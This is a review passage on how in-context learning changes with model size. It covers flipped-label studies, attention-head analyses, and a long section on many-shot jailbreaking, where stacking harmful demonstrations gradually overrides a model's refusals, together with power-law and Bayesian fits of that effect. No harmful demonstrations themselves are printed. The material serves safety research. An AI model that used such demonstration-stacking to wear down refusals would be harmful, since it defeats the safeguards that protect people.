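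The task matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the answers "yes" and "no" were swapped, in-context learning alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did significantly better.

Even the smallest models follow demonstrations that contradict what they know if they only have to repeat a word. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model answered "dog" more than 12% of the time. Qwen3 8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were. Liu concludes that larger models are more susceptible, because Qwen3 8B lost the most accuracy compared with prompts that had balanced labels. However, Qwen3 8B scored 86% with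 balanced labels while the other models scored between 51% and 70%, and nearly all of them ended at 0% or 1%, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of size. It does show that a model can abandon the correct answer without learning a new rule, since the task does not require it to learn which inputs go with which label.

### A theory of why larger models are easier to mislead

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a very simple attention model that predicts numbers. Each input is a list of features, the right answer is a weighted sum of those features, and the model estimates the weights from its demonstrations. The model can use only $r$ directions in the space of features, and $r$ stands in for its size. They prove that the best model of a given size uses the $r$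 directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger model therefore uses all the directions that a smaller one uses, plus some in which the inputs vary less.

If pretraining used long enough prompts, the expected squared error with $M$ demonstrations is approximately

$$E \approx \|\xi\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\left[(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the part of the true rule that lies within the model's $r$ directions, $\xi$ is the part outside them, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the demonstrated answers. The lengths of $s$ and $\xi$ give more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more. A larger $r$ reduces $\xi$, because more of the rule lies within the model's directions, but it also multiplies the effect of the errors.

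Suppose the rule depends on only two directions, so that $\xi = 0$ for any model with $r \geq 2$, and let $\|s\|^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $M = 16$. A small model with $r = 2$ has an error of $(3 + 2)/16$, or about 0.31. A large one with $r = 10$ has an error of $(11 + 10)/16$, or about 1.31. If $\sigma^2$ doubles, the small model's error rises to 0.44 and the large model's to 1.94. The large model's eight extra directions don't help here, and they add noise.

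Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a second simplified model, in which the answers are binary and size is the number of attention heads. They also tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, using 16 demonstrations. As the share of flipped labels grew, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, with or without instruction tuning.

The theory can explain why a few wrong labels do more harm to a larger model, but not why mainly large models adopt the reversed rule when every label is flipped. It treats wrong labels as random errors that tend to cancel out, whereas a prompt with every label flipped consistently demonstrates a different rule. The simplified regression model also includes no prior beliefs about what a label means. Its prediction is proportional to the demonstrated answers, so reversing all of them would reverse its prediction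 at any size.

### Which attention heads matter as models grow

A larger model could learn more from demonstrations by using the same components more effectively or by relying on different ones. To see whether the components change with size, Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads or FV heads in their 12 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and 19 others to measure the drop in performance, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average output over the task data.

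The researchers disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, highest-scoring first. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still did more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the damage from removing FV heads and induction heads became similar.

Because the two scores are correlated, the two sets of heads overlapped more as the researchers removed more of them. They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of heads by FV score when removing induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score when removing FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still did a great deal of damage, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of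 head mattered about equally.

FV scores, which measure how much a single head can do, show no clear trend with model size. They are highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the width of each head's output may matter, since those two Pythia models have unusually wide heads for their size. The model's reliance on FV heads compared with induction heads does change with size. The evidence comes mostly from one family, with seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama model, and none is larger than 7 billion parameters.

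### The dispute over induction heads

A year earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from larger models. They tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, the model sees sequences of four letters and has to label those that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H", as "Foo" and random ones as "Bar". These are the results with ten demonstrations, where guessing would give about 50%:

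| Change to the model | Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% of heads disabled | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads disabled | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% of heads disabled | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Induction pattern blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the difference is not an effect of depth. Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, disabling the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores removed 63.8% of the benefit that Llama 3 8B got from its demonstrations, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

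Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their findings differ from earlier work. Some earlier studies used small models, where induction heads matter more. Some used Olsson and colleagues' broad measure of in-context learning, and induction heads affect that measure more than FV heads do in models above 345 million parameters. None of the earlier studies separated induction heads from heads that also have high FV scores.

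Only the last reason can explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy and used models larger than any in the later study. They selected heads by induction score alone, so their top 1% or 3% may well have included heads that also carry function vectors. However, neither paper reports the function-vector scores of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed.

The last row of the table seems to count against this explanation, but the intervention in that experiment would probably disable an FV head too. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This did about as much damage as disabling the heads, and more in InternLM2, which suggests that the heads matter because of this lookup. But when the model is about to answer, the blocked tokens include the labels of the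 demonstrations, and Todd and colleagues found that FV heads attend mainly to the demonstrated answers.

The tasks also differ. In the letter task, the correct label always appears among the demonstrations, so a head that finds the right demonstration can copy its label. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are taken or adapted from Todd and colleagues, and often require a word that is not in the prompt, such as an opposite. Induction heads could well be important for choosing between demonstrated labels but not for producing a new word. Crosbie and Shutova also acknowledge that their experiments cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism.

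### The same kinds of heads at four sizes

Some heads do not fit neatly into either category. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how several models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstrated sentence into the activations at its label. Later heads, which the researchers call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the label from the demonstrations that match. A reader works like an induction head, except that it matches the class of a sentence instead of an identical token.

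The standard induction test, which uses repeated random tokens, does not reliably find such heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, disabling the 16 heads with the highest induction scores made the model favour the correct label more strongly, because those heads had been keeping the readers from attending to the labels. This makes it harder to tell what either side of the dispute removed when it disabled "induction heads".

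Gao and Gao then repeated the flipped-label experiment in four Qwen3 models without post-training, using 12 demonstrations. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. A margin of 1 means the model assigns the demonstrated label about 2.7 times the probability of the other. With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words both raise the margin. With flipped labels, the demonstrations still raise it, but the meaning lowers it. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the part due to the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part due to the meaning. For the largest model, these are $(6.74 + 1.05)/2 \approx 3.90$ and $(6.74 - 1.05)/2 \approx 2.85$.

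| Parameters | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Larger models follow flipped labels because the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size than the influence of word meaning, which also grows. In the smallest model the two influences cancel out, so it favors neither label on average.

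Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads at every model size. They disabled heads one at a time and found that the total effect of the readers grew from 2.1 units of margin in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest. Other heads, which the researchers call brakes, reduce the influence of word meaning, and their total effect grew from 1.7 to 4.0. The brakes' effect rose along with the margin on flipped labels, but four models from one family are too few to show that the brakes cause the trend. The largest single reader accounted for 22% of the margin in the smallest model and 15% in the largest, so the effect is spread over more heads in the larger model.

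These results suggest that, at least from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, model size affects how strong the components are more than what kind they are. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings. Their models also contain both induction heads and FV heads, and the model in which the two matter equally has only 70 million parameters.

In Qwen3 4B, post-training strengthened both the influence of the demonstrations, from 2.87 to 7.30, and the influence of word meaning, from 2.52 to 6.75, so the balance between them hardly changed. In Flan-PaLM, by contrast, the balance had shifted towards meaning. The effect of post-training on flipped labels evidently depends on the model and the training, so results from one model family should not be generalized to others.

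### Size and the benefit of more demonstrations

All these studies of attention heads use short prompts, and their results may not carry over to long ones. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the reader heads' attention using prompts with 12 demonstrations, but it failed on prompts with 18. Each head's total attention to the matching labels stayed roughly constant, so adding demonstrations mostly spread the same amount of attention over more labels.

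Behavioural experiments cover a wider range of sizes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, with 2 to 235 billion parameters. It used questions about images where the right answer may contradict what a model has learned to expect. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. The 32- and 235-billion-parameter models gained more on the complex version of the task than on the simple one. Both versions used the same answer format, so these models probably learned more than the format. This extends Wei and colleagues' finding to recent models and to images.

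With hundreds of demonstrations, stronger models do not always benefit more. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, gave models tables of numbers without column names and asked them to predict the class of new rows. These tasks resemble the nonsense-label experiments, since the model has little except the demonstrations to go on. This was the average accuracy:

| Demonstrations | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Random forest |
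|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| 64 | 59.6% | 60.4% | 57.2% | 71.4% |
| 512 | 58.8% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 77.7% |

o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gained less than two points from 504 extra demonstrations and did slightly worse with 512 than with 64. Qwen2.5 7B started lower but gained more than eight points and overtook it. The examples contained much more usable information than any of these models extracted, as the random forest shows. This is a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, and it gained almost 19 points from the same number of examples.

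OpenAI has not published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, so comparing them does not cleanly isolate the effect of size. But the study also includes a comparison with size held fixed, in which the researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 7B on about three million artificial prediction tasks, with up to 1,024 demonstrations each. The resulting model scored 58.4% with eight demonstrations and 75.3% with 512, close to the random forest and far ahead of both OpenAI models. Training on long lists of examples made more difference on these tasks than any difference among the ordinary models.

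## How does the effect of harmful examples grow with their number and with model size?

Flipped labels test whether demonstrations can override the ordinary meaning of a word, while harmful demonstrations have to override the refusal of harmful requests that developers deliberately built into the model. In the founding study of harmful demonstrations, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that the effect grew along a simple curve as they added demonstrations. The effect was also often stronger in larger models, but the evidence for this is much more limited.

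### From 5 demonstrations to 256

The study covered five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The study ran three kinds of test. The first used requests that a model should refuse, for example about weapons or disinformation. The second used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with demonstrations that answered as someone with that trait would. The third used harmless questions, with insults as the demonstrated answers.

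In the researchers' summary, the demonstrations did not work at all on Claude 2.0 when there were 5 of them, and worked consistently when there were 256. The detailed results for the first kind of test give a better idea of what this means. They show the share of harmful answers, as judged by an automatic classifier:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
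|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The original figures are all multiples of 1/256, so the first two rows probably represent zero to three harmful answers each. Claude 2.0 still refused a good share of the requests even with the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. "Consistently" must therefore mean that the effect appeared on every test, not in every answer. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau, although the discrimination category rose only three points in the last step.

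The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the behaviour. About 8 were enough for Claude 2.0 to answer with an insult more than half the time, and 256 took the rate above 90%. But 8 demonstrations had almost no effect on its responses to the dangerous requests, perhaps because post-training discourages giving dangerous instructions more strongly than it discourages rudeness.

About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the malign answers on the personality test close to 100% of the time. Llama 2's window of only 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations it could be given. This is the broadest result in the study, since it covers models from four developers, but the behaviour is also the easiest to produce, because the model only has to answer "yes" or "no" rather than write out dangerous instructions.

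A separate group within the team repeated the main experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best other technique that HarmBench's developers had tried on this model reached 2%. The replication makes a coding error an unlikely explanation for the main result, though the group belonged to the same team and tested the same model.

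### The power law

Percentages say little about the first few demonstrations, because nearly all of them are zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the NLL of harmful answers. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law on all three kinds of test:

$$\text{NLL} = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The other three terms are constants that the researchers fitted to the data:

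- $C$ sets the height of the curve. With one demonstration the NLL is $C + K$, so a larger $C$ means that the harmful answer starts out less likely.
- $\alpha$, the exponent, sets the speed. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the part of the NLL above $K$ by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, that part halves. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it falls by about 29%.
- $K$ is the floor, the level that the NLL approaches as $n$ grows without limit.

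If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with slope $-\alpha$ and intercept $\log C$, which is why researchers call the starting level the intercept.

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given NLL. When $K = 0$, this is $n = (C/\text{NLL})^{1/\alpha}$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C = 10$ and the target is an NLL of 1, which is a probability of about 37%. This takes $10^2 = 100$ demonstrations if $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 10 if $\alpha = 1$. If developers double $C$ to 20, the number rises from 100 to 400 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and from 10 to 20 with $\alpha = 1$.

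Raising the intercept therefore means that more demonstrations are needed to reach the target, and can mean many more when learning is slow, but a long enough prompt still reaches it. This is why Anil and colleagues judge defences largely by whether they reduce the exponent. Raising the floor, $K$, would also work. If $K$ were 0.5 in the first example, reaching the target would take 400 demonstrations instead of 100, and if $K$ were 1 or more, no number would be enough.

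However, a model with a high NLL floor is not always safe. For Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues plot NLLs between roughly 400 and 560 on the dangerous requests, with prompts of 1 to 64 demonstrations. An NLL of 400 is a probability so small that the model would never produce that answer. Yet with 64 demonstrations the same model gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the requests. Both results can be true because the NLL covers only one wording of the answer, which is probably hundreds of tokens long. On such tests the change in NLL is informative, but its absolute level is almost useless for estimating how often a model complies. The two measures are much closer on yes/no questions, where there is hardly any choice of wording.

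The simple law also breaks down for very short prompts. At $n = 0$ it gives an infinite NLL, and on the personality test the models settled onto a straight line only after enough demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a modified version:

$$\text{NLL} = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

Extra demonstrations make little difference when $n$ is far below the constant $n_c$, and the curve behaves like an ordinary power law when $n$ is far above it. This version starts at $C + K$ with no demonstrations and fits the psychopathy questions well, though the researchers acknowledge that the good fit may come simply from having one more parameter to adjust.

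### Is the number of demonstrations the right thing to count?

Both versions of the law imply that every added demonstration makes the harmful answer more likely. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that in several Llama and Qwen models, the share of harmful answers sometimes fell as the number of demonstrations grew, then rose again near the maximum length. This does not refute the power law, because they counted harmful answers instead of measuring NLL, and most of their prompts also contained an instruction encouraging harmful behaviour. It is, however, a reason not to use a smooth NLL curve to predict how often a model will comply. Their results also suggest that a long context may weaken a model's refusals, whatever the demonstrations contain.

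The share of harmful demonstrations can also matter, so length is not the whole explanation. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four open models between 4 and 128 demonstrations of an assistant complying with every request, some harmful and the others ordinary. They tested each mix on 1,404 harmful requests. With the total number of demonstrations held fixed, compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, compliance stayed low throughout.

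The effect of harmful demonstrations also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and added ordinary ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B complied with fewer harmful requests. OLMo 3.1 32B showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS 20B complied very slightly more. A law with $n$ as its only variable describes prompts in which every demonstration is harmful, but in a mixed prompt the other demonstrations can raise or lower compliance, depending on the model.

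### Similar curves on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues suspected that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanisms as any others. To test this, they measured in-context learning on six question-answering datasets unrelated to harmful requests, including tests of trivia, logic and common sense. The NLL of the stated answers again followed power laws.

If the same parts of a model learn from harmful and harmless demonstrations, a defence that stops the model learning from harmful ones may also weaken its ability to learn from harmless ones, which people use for legitimate work. But the researchers call their result only "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related, and this caution seems right. They ran the harmless tests on the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before post-training, and not on the model that refused the dangerous requests. Also, a formula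 with three adjustable constants can fit many smoothly falling curves.

The study's own theory gives another reason for caution. Anil and colleagues work out two simple mechanisms, both of which produce a power law. In the first, an attention head averages the vectors $v_i$ that it collects from $n$ demonstrations:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Individual demonstrations differ from one another at random, and these differences gradually cancel out. The average probability of the harmful answer then approaches its limit $p_\infty$ approximately as

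$$p_n \approx p_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the second mechanism, the head also puts some attention on the marker at the start of the text. As demonstrations accumulate, the marker's share of the attention shrinks roughly as $1/n$, which produces a term of the same form.

Because two different mechanisms can produce the same curve, harmful and harmless learning could follow the same curve through different mechanisms. The researchers did not test either mechanism in a real model. In the simplest case, both mechanisms give an exponent of 1 for every model size, so they do not explain why larger models would learn faster.

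### Model size in the Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues studied the effect of model size by giving the same kind of prompts to five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled "tiny" to "huge". All five had been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers fitted a separate power law to each. The larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were larger. The conference version of the paper describes many-shot jailbreaking as "often" more effective on larger models.

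Anthropic's article on the study suggests that harmful examples may have more effect on larger models because these models tend to be better at in-context learning, on at least some tasks. This fits the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models followed the demonstrations more. The finding worried the researchers because the models with the most dangerous knowledge might be the easiest to mislead.

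A larger exponent does not make a model less safe at every prompt length. Post-training may also give a larger model a higher intercept, as one might expect from Nguyen's finding that larger models have a stronger preference for harmless tasks. Suppose that $K$ is zero for both models, that a small model has $C = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that a large one has $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.75$. These numbers are again invented:

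| Demonstrations | NLL, small model | NLL, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The large model is more resistant than the small one with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but less resistant with more than 16. A test with short prompts and a test with long ones could therefore correctly rank the same two models in opposite orders.

The comparison between model sizes has several limitations. It covers only one developer's models, from a single family that is now several generations old. Anthropic has not disclosed their sizes, so readers cannot calculate how quickly the exponent grows with the number of parameters. It is also unclear whether post-training was equally effective at every size. The models and data are proprietary, which rules out an exact replication. The paper gives no error bars because the researchers preferred to show a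 trend on several datasets than to measure one dataset precisely. That is a fair choice for showing the effect of more demonstrations, where the change is enormous, but it is less satisfactory for comparing slopes between five models.

Another limitation is that the best-known evidence that larger models are more susceptible seems to come from questions about personality traits, not requests for dangerous help. The paper does not name the dataset behind its main plot of model size, but the NLLs there run from about 0.1 to 1. In the same study, only the yes/no personality questions have values that low. Insults have NLLs of around 100 or more, and answers to dangerous requests have NLLs of 400 or more.

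### A joint law for size and number

An appendix to the same paper combines the number of demonstrations and the size of the model in one formula. It uses an older line of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters:

$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

The first term depends only on $n$, the number of demonstrations. The second depends only on $N$, the number of parameters, and replaces the floor $K$. The remaining six symbols are constants. Model size changes the floor but not the speed of learning, because $\alpha_n$ is the same for every model.

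Under this law, a larger model still needs fewer demonstrations to reach a given NLL. Suppose the first term is $10(1+n)^{-0.5}$ for both models, the floor is 4 for a small model and 1 for a large one, and the target is 6. The first term must fall to 2 for the small model, which takes 24 demonstrations, but only to 5 for the large one, which takes 3. The large model needs an eighth as many demonstrations even though both have the same exponent. Needing fewer demonstrations is therefore not evidence of a larger exponent, and the two findings about the Claude 2.0 family have to be judged separately.

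The joint law fitted two harmless datasets well: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions. An exponent that rises with model size on that test would explain the failure, but so would other departures from the formula. On the harmless tasks, the joint law does not support the idea that larger models learn faster from each added demonstration. Anil and colleagues present the law as a tentative result and do not reconcile it with the larger exponents they found in the Claude 2.0 family.

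### Later tests of the size trend

No well-known study has repeated the Claude 2.0 comparison with hundreds of harmful demonstrations and several sizes of a recent model. The system cards (safety reports) that developers published with new models in 2025 and 2026 contain no well-known comparison of this kind either. Existing studies each cover part of the question.

The closest is by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They tested four sizes of the Qwen3-VL image-and-text models with up to 12 harmful demonstrations. These are the rates of harmful answers in the text version of the test. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how much the odds of a harmful answer (its probability divided by the probability of any other answer) grew between 0 and 12 demonstrations:

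| Parameters | 0 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 12 shots | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.0% | 52.0% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 4.3 |
| 4 billion | 29.6% | 46.2% | 57.6% | 63.1% | 4.1 |
| 8 billion | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 5.9 |
| 30 billion | 20.8% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 60.3% | 5.8 |

The larger models gave fewer harmful answers at every point, including when the test used images. But the demonstrations had a greater effect on the two larger models. This resembles the left-hand part of the invented example, in which the larger model is more resistant at first but then loses that advantage. The experiment stopped at 12 demonstrations, so it is unknown whether the curves would cross with hundreds.

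There are other reasons to be cautious about the table. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not simply a bigger version of the others. The prompts also contained other adversarial changes, which probably partly explain why the rates are so much higher than those of Claude 2.0 with 8 demonstrations. In the same test, the rate rose from 10.8% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.5, so harmful demonstrations can evidently still affect models from 2026. Zhang and colleagues explain the rise with a Bayesian model, in which each demonstration counts as evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour.

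Kim and colleagues report that the larger models in their tests were more vulnerable, which agrees with the original finding. But their result is more about long prompts in general than about harmful demonstrations, so it does not show that larger models learn more from each harmful example.

Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as size. In Dai and Patel's experiments, the resistant model, GPT-OSS 20B, had 20 billion parameters, while the susceptible ones had 8, 31 and 32 billion. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS 20B specifically to withstand many harmful demonstrations. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at several stages of its post-training, which keeps the size constant. After supervised fine-tuning, adding ordinary demonstrations made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. After the next stage, which trained it on people's preferences between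 answers, this effect was gone.

Safety tests that are not specific to many-shot prompting also show no single trend with model size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares open models under various attacks and finds no general correlation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families the larger models were less safe. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that safety levels off at around 4 billion parameters in the families it examines, and that beyond this post-training matters more than scale. Developers may not give every size in a family the same safety training, so even a clear trend within one family could come from training instead of size. Separating the two would require testing models of several sizes with identical post-training, using prompts long enough to measure each model's exponent.

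## Can the number of examples at which behaviour changes be predicted?

Anil and colleagues' power law describes how quickly a harmful answer becomes more likely, but for long answers it gives little idea of when a model will start to comply. Two later studies try to predict the change in behaviour. Both treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising a belief as evidence comes in. Their formulas closely fit measured behaviour on simple questions, but there is much less evidence that they can predict the effect of a long prompt from the results of short ones.

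### Demonstrations as evidence

To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is reading, such as a recipe or a legal contract. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning is the same process, in which the model infers which hidden "concept" produced the demonstrations and continues the text to match. They showed that this happens when the pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that generate sequences of symbols.

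On this account, a model starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each task before it has seen any demonstrations. Each demonstration then raises the probability of the tasks that make it likely and lowers that of the others. Take the simplest case, with one suppressed task and one default. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the suppressed task against the default after $n$ demonstrations:

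$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times r^n$$

Here $\rho$ is the prior probability of the suppressed task, and $r$ is how many times likelier each demonstration is under that task than under the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r = 9$, and compare a prior of 0.01 with one of 0.001:

| Demonstrations | Odds, prior 0.01 | Probability | Odds, prior 0.001 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
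| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 45% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73 | 42% |
| 4 | 66 | 99% | 6.6 | 87% |

With the higher prior, the probability of the suppressed task jumps from 8% to 88% between the first demonstration and the third. Cutting the prior tenfold delays this jump by only about one demonstration, because each demonstration multiplies the odds by nearly ten. Even a millionfold cut would delay it by only about six. If the demonstrations were weaker evidence, with $r = 1.5$, a tenfold cut would delay it by almost six. How much protection a lower prior gives therefore depends heavily on how informative the demonstrations are.

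Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log \text{odds}_n = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + n \log r$$

The log-odds rise in a straight line, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

This account works very well for small models trained on artificial tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of problem, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Depending on how many different tasks a model had trained on, and for how long, it behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only the tasks seen in training or like one that considers every task of the same kind. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly. The account is harder to apply to large language models, because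 nobody knows what tasks they distinguish or what prior they give to each.

### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula that researchers can fit to a real model. For two tasks, the probability of the demonstrated answer after $n$ demonstrations is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,\kappa n+1} + (1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,\kappa n} + (1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,\kappa n}}$$

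It has four quantities to fit:

- $\rho$ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task.
- $P_+$ is the probability that the model gives the answer when it is certain of the task. This is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- $P_-$ is the probability of the same answer under the default.
- $\kappa$, the efficiency, is the number of Bayesian updates that one demonstration is worth. It allows for the fact that a demonstration has many tokens and may be more or less informative.

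If $P_+ = 0.9$, $P_- = 0.1$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, each demonstration is nine times likelier under the suppressed task, as in the table above. The probability of the demonstrated answer is then 11% with no demonstrations, 17% with one, 46% with two and 80% with three, and it levels off at 90%. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, reaching the same probabilities would take twice as many demonstrations. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the formula can only describe average behaviour.

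Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models they had trained on sequences from five hidden Markov models. They compared it with the power law, the modified power law from Anil and colleagues' appendix, and a logistic curve. They measured error by dividing the typical gap between predicted and observed probabilities by the average observed probability. When they fitted each law to a whole curve, the Bayesian law did no better than the others, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.027 for each of them.

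When they fitted the laws to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. This is the result that matters most for forecasting, but the advantage over the power law disappears as soon as the fit uses more data. These are the errors averaged over five model sizes:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
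|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian form seems to help when there is very little data, perhaps because it rules out some implausible curves. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because the data came from a mixture of five processes, which is what the Bayesian theory assumes.

### Does post-training change only the prior?

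The law has separate terms for a model's prior probability for a task and how well it can perform that task, so Arora and colleagues used it to test which of the two post-training changes. They fine-tuned their toy models on sequences from only one of the five processes, which suppressed the other four. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior suddenly shifted towards the favoured process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. If the same were true of real models, developers would have to post-train a larger model more to suppress a behaviour equally well. But the toy models have only 22 to 114 million parameters, and the effect of size looked even stronger in a version of the experiment where the smaller models were undertrained.

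Training the models on preferences between answers changed the prior, but it also reduced the probabilities that the models gave to correct continuations, even for the process it was supposed to favour. All four laws fitted worse after either kind of post-training, with errors two to three times as high. This is a problem for safety forecasts, which are mainly useful for post-trained models.

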